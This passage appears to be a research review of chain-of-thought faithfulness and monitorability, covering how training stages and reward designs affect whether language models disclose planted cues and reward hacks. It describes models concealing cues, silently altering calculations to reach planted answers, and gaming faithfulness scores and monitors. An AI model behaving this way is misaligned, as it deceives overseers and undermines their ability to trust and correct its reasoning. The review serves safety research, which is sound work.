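The large improvement from the pretrained model to the supervised fine-tuned one came mostly from a change in format. In 85% of the pretrained model's concealing responses, the text ran on for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, and never addressed the metadata. In others, the model wrote no reasoning or wrote it after the answer. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reason before answering, so its responses included reasoning where an acknowledgement could appear.

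The improvement also looks smaller as a share of all answers. After supervised fine-tuning, about 8% of all responses gave the planted answer and concealed the cue (43% of nearly 20%). For the pretrained model, the share was between 5% and 10%. Undetected influence may therefore not have fallen at all, because the fine-tuned model also followed the cue more often. Both figures include some responses in which the model would have picked the planted answer even without the cue.

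The model could write proper reasoning both after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization, but it handled the answer planted in the metadata differently. After supervised fine-tuning, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and reluctantly chose the planted answer. After preference optimization, it no longer expressed this doubt. Instead, it changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through a calculation to reach the planted answer, or reinterpreted the question to make that answer correct. A smaller, noisier check on 60 GPQA questions showed the same rise in concealment.

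Reasoning before answering also seemed to reduce unfaithful behaviour less in the preference-optimized version. In the other three versions, it lowered Dhoot's measure of unfaithful behaviour by 8 to 13 percentage points compared with answering immediately. In the preference-optimized version, it raised the measure by 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

Concealment stayed about the same after reinforcement learning, but this result may depend on the judge. In 72% of the cases where the final version followed the cue, it did not cite the planted answer and based its choice on other parts of the metadata, such as a listed success rate. Young found that one judge accepted vague references to metadata as acknowledgements. Faithfulness could therefore appear to improve at this stage under a lenient judge and decline under a strict one.

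### An early gain from outcome-based reinforcement learning

Two 2025 studies, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues) and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, reported a more encouraging pattern. Both found that reasoning often becomes more informative early in outcome-based reinforcement learning, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text, and that the gain then levels off or partly reverses. OpenAI's summary of its study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, adds that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.

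Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general the early gain is. They started from two small models that could already write long reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They trained copies of each for 800 steps on different data, drawn from mathematics, code, science, and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. They rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, the right format.

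The tests added cues that were not in the training, such as a professor's opinion, code that accepts only one answer, and a message about unauthorized access. A monitor read each response and judged whether the cue had influenced it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and, like Hase and Potts's G-mean, penalizes false alarms. The table gives averages over both models on science, code and general questions.

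| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column somewhat exaggerates the gain because it uses the best score from the first 300 steps, and the late column measures further progress from that peak. Even a score that only fluctuated at random would show an early gain and then little more. But Xiong and colleagues saw the same quick rise and levelling off in most of the training curves, so choosing the best early score is unlikely to explain all of this pattern.

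Training on a subject did not always make a model more monitorable on that subject. After training on science, Qwen3 became slightly less monitorable on science questions, and much less monitorable on code and on a test that encourages the model to hide dangerous knowledge. Mixed data worked better. The DeepSeek model's best score was 0.388 after training on instructions alone, 0.420 after training on the other three kinds of data, and 0.500 after training on all four.

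Training on instructions also helped as a later stage. When the researchers trained the models on the other three kinds of data for 600 steps and then on instructions for another 600, the best scores were 0.566 for DeepSeek and 0.639 for Qwen3, the highest for either model. These runs were 50% longer than the others, but further training without instructions had added little, so the extra steps are probably not the main reason. Xiong and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy explicit constraints teaches a model to keep its reasoning consistent with its output. If so, training on data without cues can help make a model more faithful.

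Improving at the tasks did not reliably make a model more monitorable, since the correlation between accuracy and monitorability was positive for some combinations of model and subject and negative for others. Training the DeepSeek model on problems it usually got wrong gave an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for problems it usually got right. Letting it write longer responses during training made it slightly more accurate but lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but that result concerns how long a model reasons when in use, not the length limit set during training.

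#### Whether the reasoning became more open

The score could improve without any change in how openly the model writes about cues, because it measures detection with the upper bound that Fu and colleagues criticized. That bound can rise just because training has weakened the cue.

The score also leaves out questions on which the cue had no apparent effect, but a few responses per question cannot identify these reliably. Suppose the model gives the cued wrong answer 10% of the time with or without the cue. With four cued responses and eight uncued ones, the cue will appear to have an effect on about 29% of such questions. The monitor will correctly find no influence in the reasoning, but this will count as a failure. If training makes the model more consistent and the 10% falls to 2%, only about 8% of these questions will enter the average by mistake, and the score will rise because there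 are fewer false failures.

This would fit one of Xiong and colleagues' main findings, that monitorability tended to be higher when the model was less uncertain about each next word. On medical questions, the correlation between uncertainty and monitorability was −0.82 for the DeepSeek model. They think training narrows the model to a few patterns of reasoning that are easier to monitor. They may also be right, and separating the two explanations would require many more responses per question. The same doubt applies to the lower scores on harder test questions, where chance matches are more common.

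Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs that the answers depended more on the reasoning. In higher-scoring versions, attention from the answer to the reasoning was lower, and attention from both to the prompt was higher. They warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, since a model that attends strongly to the prompt will tend to mention the cue whether or not its reasoning leads to the answer.

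A test on the reasoning itself gave a better result for Qwen3. The researchers took reasoning written by a larger model, changed its conclusion, and checked whether the tested model's answer followed. Versions of Qwen3 that scored well on cues mostly did well on this test too, but the link was less consistent for the DeepSeek model. A model can pass by copying the last line, so passing shows that its answer depends on the stated conclusion but doesn't show that it depends on the earlier steps.

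The scores provide some evidence about transfer. Versions that scored well on science questions also tended to score well on code and general questions, which used the same three types of cue. The correlation with mathematics was weaker. Many of the mathematics problems had no answer options and used other cues, such as answers bought on the dark web, and either difference could explain the weaker correlation.

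### Changes that begin in pretraining

Later stages work on abilities that a model already has, some of which make its reasoning less necessary. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two of these abilities: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and changing what the chain of thought contains when asked, which is called controllability.

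Models are better at reasoning without writing out their steps if pretraining gave them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Because pretraining aims to lower perplexity, developers can hardly avoid strengthening unwritten reasoning as they improve their models in the usual way.

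Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. But earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly with more post-training and with longer reasoning. The effect of post-training may depend on what it contains, as the effect on monitorability did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

Both measures test what a model can do. A model that can solve the bottle question silently may still report the professor's influence accurately, and one that can reword its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect proxies but concludes that together they suggest chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models also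 suggest that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Faithfulness training may therefore be harder on the successors of today's models, even with a method that works now. Most of the experiments on transfer used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and many of those models were much less able to reason silently than current leading models.

### Separating the cause from the stage

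When Olmo 3 went from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization, the training method, the data and the model's abilities all changed together, so a difference between the two versions could have many causes. Preference optimization might discourage admissions of doubt in general, perhaps because the preferred responses sound more confident. Or the preferred responses in this one dataset might contain few such admissions. Dhoot describes the work as a case study of one family of models and recommends experiments that control the data at each stage.

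The order of the stages could also matter. Reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 began from a model that already concealed the cue more than half the time. Turpin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habit the model already has, and they explain the rise in acknowledgements after verbalization fine-tuning this way. If so, Olmo 3 might have acknowledged the cue more often had reinforcement learning come straight after supervised fine-tuning. Nobody can tell from the four public versions, because each one inherits the effects of all the stages before it.

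Comparisons between releases are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than for earlier models. Astra reportedly also has a different architecture, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. The decline could therefore come from the architecture, better pretraining, later training or a combination of these.

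The name of a training stage can be misleading about what was rewarded. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. Someone comparing those models from outside would have assumed that the reward ignored their reasoning. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

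Changing one thing at a time gives much better evidence. Google did something close to this in a small training run described in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). When the reward process could see the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning text caused the decline in mentions, and that reinforcement learning without such pressure need not make a model less open.

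The same approach would show whether the effects of faithfulness training last. A developer could take one model with faithfulness training and one without, put both through identical later stages, and measure acknowledgement and cue influence after each stage. If the difference between the models disappeared during preference optimization, for example, the developer could change the data for that stage or move the faithfulness training after it. Moving it later is a realistic option because Anwar and colleagues found that a separate stage of monitorability training can restore much of the monitorability that earlier training removed.

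## When a faithfulness measure becomes a gamed proxy

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A faithfulness test can be useful on the responses a model ordinarily writes but misleading on responses that training has selected for passing it. Ordinarily, if the model's reasoning gives the professor as the reason for an answer, that is good evidence that he influenced it, because the model has little other reason to write this. Such statements become weaker evidence once training rewards them, because the model then has another reason to write them.

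*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple version of the problem:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measured score, G is the property that matters and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Then on average half of any gain in M from selecting high scores is a gain in G, so M overstates the improvement, but selecting more strictly still improves G. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of G, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among those scores M and G can be negatively correlated.

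A trick that earns a perfect score without any faithfulness is an extreme error of this kind. Choosing the best of a few ordinary responses will seldom find such a trick, but long training can. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar distinction between typical outputs and those that result from optimizing too hard. Selection can also favour a trait that is only correlated with quality. In a hypothetical example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward favours length, and training produces longer answers that are no better.

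Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a faithfulness score can rise sharply without any change in the explanations. The explanations were highlighted words, and the score was the drop in a model's confidence when those words were deleted. The researchers trained a detector to recognize text with missing words, then set the model's confidence close to zero whenever the detector found such text. On film reviews, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for intact reviews stayed the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the detector, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it. Because the researchers designed this trick themselves, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

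### Explanations that please a reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores responses roughly as people would. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, point out that a reward model receives only the text, so it can't detect whether an explanation matches how the language model reached its answer. They tested the consequences on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in two settings. In Math Book, the prompt contains an algebra problem, its worked solution and an instruction not to use the solution. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentions someone's occupation, and the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

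In the first experiment, researchers sampled 16 responses per question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. This isn't clear evidence of more concealed copying, because reward models are also good at picking correct answers, and the model's advantage over one without access to the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. BiasQA gives clearer evidence of concealment. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap between the model and one that saw a neutral word instead of the occupation grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but acknowledgements rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

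Their remedy gives the reward model evidence about what caused the answer. They remove the solution or the occupation and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response, such as an admission that the model used the solution, before the reward model scores it. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was also the correct or stereotyped one and the new answer is not.

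The table shows the share of unfaithful responses after preference optimization with two reward models. A response counts as unfaithful if it gives the correct or stereotyped answer only when the forbidden information is present and doesn't acknowledge using it.

| Training | Math Book, 8B reward model | Math Book, 27B reward model | BiasQA, 8B reward model | BiasQA, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
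| None | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Sentence added after any change | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Sentence added under the stricter rule | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

The ordinary reward did substantial harm in only one of the four cases. The remedy worked well on BiasQA but made little difference on Math Book. The remedy also penalizes using the forbidden information even when the response admits doing so, so it mainly teaches the model to ignore that information. The stricter rule is almost the same as the rule used for evaluation, so the evaluation is not an independent test of it. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only two controlled settings and that good altered prompts can be hard to write. A developer also has to know which information to remove.

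### Rewards for informative reasoning

Penalizing unwanted reasoning can make a chain of thought less informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested whether an additional reward could prevent this. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on three tasks with exploitable rewards. In the code task, the reward depended only on passing two visible tests. In the mathematics task, any negative number was accepted as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the reward required only that the result compile.

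One of their rewards paid the model when a monitor reading its reasoning correctly judged whether it was cheating. This trains directly for monitor accuracy, but it requires knowing which responses cheat. The other needs no such labels. It samples 16 responses per prompt and compares how well each answer fits its own reasoning and the whole group's reasoning:

information score = log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log(average of P(answer | reasoning) over the 16 chains)

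Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% given its own reasoning and an average probability of 20% across the group's chains. The score is then log 4, or about 1.4. If every chain makes the answer equally likely, the score is zero.

With the label-free reward, monitor accuracy stayed high on code and mathematics, closely matching the labelled reward, but held up less well on Lean. Cheating disappeared on code, never emerged on mathematics and became less common on Lean. A monitor that always outputs "no cheating" is right whenever the model doesn't cheat, so part of the high accuracy on code and mathematics probably came from the lack of cheating rather than from more informative reasoning.

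A rating that was not used in either reward gives better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini rated how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, from 0 to 4. Adding the label-free reward to otherwise identical runs raised the rating from 1.67 to 2.60 on code and from 0.97 to 2.47 on Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on mathematics, where it was already high.

A weaker correlation between two measures isn't enough to show that a model is gaming one of them. During training on code, the average correlation between the information score and monitor accuracy was 0.84 without the label-free reward and 0.19 with it. Gaming can cause such a drop, as Goodhart's law predicts, but here both measures stayed high, which left little variation to correlate.

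A model might raise the information score by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such cases on the three tasks, but the models may have had too few details about the reward to exploit it. The researchers therefore trained gpt-oss-120b on hard science questions, with prompts that gave different amounts of detail about the reward.

| Reward | Prompt | Accuracy | Information score | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Judged to be deliberate gaming |
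|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Ordinary | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Information | States that predictable answers earn reward | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Information | Explains the score and how to exploit it | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task only | Ordinary | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Task only | Explains the score and how to exploit it | 89.8% | 0.041 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

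Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and barely affected the score, but copying rose from 4% to 55%, which makes this less reassuring. The judge looked for an intention to exploit the reward, so it could miss a model that had learned to repeat its answer without that intention. Still, the information score rose by only a quarter. Repetition adds little to that score if the other chains also make the same answer likely.

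A model can also earn a high information score without mentioning the professor. For example, it might reason in some responses to the bottle question that ice shrinks and answer A, and in others that ice expands and answer B, so that each answer fits its reasoning. In related work, Anwar and colleagues prove that a link between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for useful monitoring.

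#### Rewards that did not improve faithfulness

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded dependence on the reasoning more directly. Their model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Both terms are 0 or 1. Dependence is 1 if the model's decision changes when its reasoning is cut short. On a measure of decision quality that weights speaking and silence equally, the trained model scored 0.549, the original 0.536, and a model trained for accuracy alone 0.520. These differences are no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training. The faithfulness checks also showed little change.

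Mendi and Bent found a flaw in their reward by running a control. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The model was reacting largely to the broken format, so it could have earned the bonus by depending on having some text in that position, whatever the text said. Mendi and Bent present this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but the dependence they rewarded did not rise, so they did not show that the model exploited the flaw. Weak training probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. In the original setup, every response in a group earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, and the model learns nothing from such groups. When Mendi and Bent reduced this to about 3 in 16 and trained for longer, decision quality levelled off in the same range.

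*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a different problem in models that read images. Training that rewarded only correct answers supported by consistent reasoning favoured easy strategies, such as following correct captions or correct reasoning that the researchers had put in the prompt. Those strategies earned full reward without requiring the model to tell a good caption from a misleading one.

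### Checking stated reasons under search pressure

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an AI agent that could optimize against a check on its explanations. The agent designed machine-learning systems for six datasets and gave reasons for its choices, such as which features of a loan applicant mattered. To check a claim about a feature, the researchers removed the feature, retrained the system and measured the loss of accuracy:

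consistency score = average over claims of max(0, accuracy − accuracy after contradicting the claim)

The check needs no human labels, but an agent can raise the average by omitting weak claims. In an invented example, an agent makes eight claims, and contradicting two of them costs 4 points of accuracy each while the others cost nothing. The average is 1 point. If the agent states only those two claims, the average becomes 4 points, although its design is the same. (The version Lee and colleagues ran tests some claims together, which weakens this incentive.)

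A failure to find gaming means little if the agent had no reason to try it. Lee and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the score affects the search:

pressure ratio = average weighted consistency score ÷ standard deviation of accuracy across designs

In their usual setup, the ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, so the score barely affected the search. They then raised its weight until the ratio reached 42 on one dataset and 64 on another, but the agent still did not state fewer claims. When they explained the scoring rule and told it to state fewer, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. The agent could therefore use this trick, but the search didn't find it. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to the setup, in which the agent made at most 38 proposals per run and received no feedback on the number of claims.

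In another experiment, the agent could test up to four features before submitting each design. On a credit-risk dataset, the share of its claims that passed the check rose from 40% to 50%, while the consistency score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. On a synthetic dataset, it made 42% fewer claims and the held-out score fell from 0.188 to 0.095, but the pass rate alone would not have revealed the drop on either dataset.

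These falls are weaker evidence of gaming than they appear. The scoring rules treat small designs differently, which affected both datasets. The score is also very noisy. When Lee and colleagues ran one configuration twice, the held-out scores differed by a factor of up to 2.7. Either run could serve as the baseline, so noise alone could produce a fall by half.

### Rewards that agree or conflict

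Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for predicting, before training, whether it is safe to reward the reasoning text. It compares the reward for the text with the reward for the answer. If the two agree or are independent, it predicts that rewarding the text is safe. If they conflict, so that a model must give up some of one to get more of the other, it predicts that the reasoning will become less informative. Ferreira and colleagues' Math Book setting has such a conflict, because using the solution helps the model earn the reward for a correct answer, but admitting that it used the solution lowers the score.

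Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has no explicit reward, but the response it trains the model to copy plays the same role. When the training works, the model ignores the professor, so it can copy a response that never mentions him and still reason accurately. When he still sways the answer, accurate reasoning would mention him, which conflicts with copying the response. The framework therefore predicts that BCT will make models less open about cues that still influence them, as Imran and colleagues found. Their rate-matching method avoids this conflict because it rewards only the answer.

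Counterfactual simulation training rewards text that lets an observer predict what the model would answer without the cue, and it doesn't favour following or rejecting the professor. The two goals are independent, so under the framework this training should be safe. Hase and Potts's results are consistent with that, since acknowledgements rose sharply with few false alarms and accuracy usually fell by only one or two points. But if a developer combined the method with a reward model that penalises admissions, the goals would conflict. The classification therefore has to cover everything the training rewards, including in stages unrelated to faithfulness.

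### Warning signs

Training that teaches a model to game a faithfulness measure should produce some signs that training for faithfulness would not. None of these signs is conclusive, and some are much more informative than others.

Training on one faithfulness measure may raise only that score. When Sun and colleagues used preference optimization to train Llama on the added-mistakes test, its score on that test nearly doubled, while its early-answering and filler-token scores hardly moved. Gaming could produce this pattern, but so could a narrow, real improvement. A rise in several scores doesn't rule out gaming either, because one trick may work on all of them. A held-out test is useful if the suspected trick would lower the model's score on it.

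Paraphrasing is such a test for training on damaged reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the paraphrasing score usually got worse when training on added mistakes worked. This is the most specific of the signs, as long as the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

In acknowledgement training, the corresponding sign is a rise in false confessions. Hase and Potts did not see one on sentence pairs, where false alarms stayed rare. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a Gemma model, it mentioned the professor more often whether or not it gave his answer, which may be such a rise. Researchers can detect this sign only if they have enough questions on which the cue has no effect, and Turpin and colleagues had almost none left after reinforcement learning.

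Longer reasoning is weak evidence that a model is gaming a faithfulness measure. Hase and Potts found that reasoning grew longer when they used reinforcement learning alone, and they suggest that the training reinforced an existing link between length and faithfulness. Their rewriting method did better without making the reasoning longer, so the extra words were unnecessary, but they could still have contained real acknowledgements. A model can also game a test by writing less, if a shorter text gives it fewer chances to fail.

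A model may also follow cues more often, and an acknowledgement rate can hide this because openly following more cues raises it. Suppose a model follows cues silently on 15 questions out of 100 and openly on 5. If it learns to follow them openly on another 40, its acknowledgement rate rises from 25% to 75%, while the number of silent cases stays at 15. Reporting the cue influence rate makes the change visible. Verbalization fine-tuning alone slightly increased the influence of cues. Their influence rose much more during the reinforcement learning that followed, but that stage rewarded the model for following cues, so the larger rise is not a sign that it was gaming a faithfulness measure.

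### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Tests kept out of training have already revealed failures that did not show up in the trained score, as in the paraphrasing results. Counting false alarms has also been useful, both for evaluating models and as part of the reward in counterfactual simulation training.

Comparing an observer who reads the reasoning with one who doesn't is another well-supported safeguard. Hase and Potts used it to show that some of their gains came from more predictable answers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found further reasons to use it in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used language models as observers to predict the output of text classifiers. Half the test cases were classifier errors, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Without explanations or examples, the observers scored above 70% on several datasets. When the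 researchers hid the class names to make the explanations matter more, an "explanation" that only revealed those names beat every genuine method. They recommend including such a worthless explanation as a baseline, which would also help in chain-of-thought studies where a text can score well by leaking the answer.

Some training methods avoid rewarding a judge's verdict on the reasoning. Jia and colleagues reward only the task result and change how the model learns from it, so there is no judge or monitor for the model to game. Their models revealed more of their exploits, but these methods have had few tests on new tasks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports promising results from training with descriptions of what a flawed reward favours, such as responses above a certain length. In one comparison, gpt-oss-20b exploited the reward every time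 with or without this training, but the training made its reasoning far more informative, raising the square of its G-mean from 0.31 to 0.91.

The evidence for causal attribution is mixed, since Ferreira and colleagues' remedy worked much better in one setting than in the other. Other ideas remain proposals. Mendi and Bent suggest rewarding dependence on the content of the reasoning after subtracting the effect of filler, but they used that control only for evaluation. They also recommend repeating each training run, because their runs differed by more than the effect of the reward. Lee and colleagues propose that studies report how much pressure a check exerted and how many claims the agent made. These figures would help readers judge a report that no gaming occurred, but they wouldn't prevent gaming.
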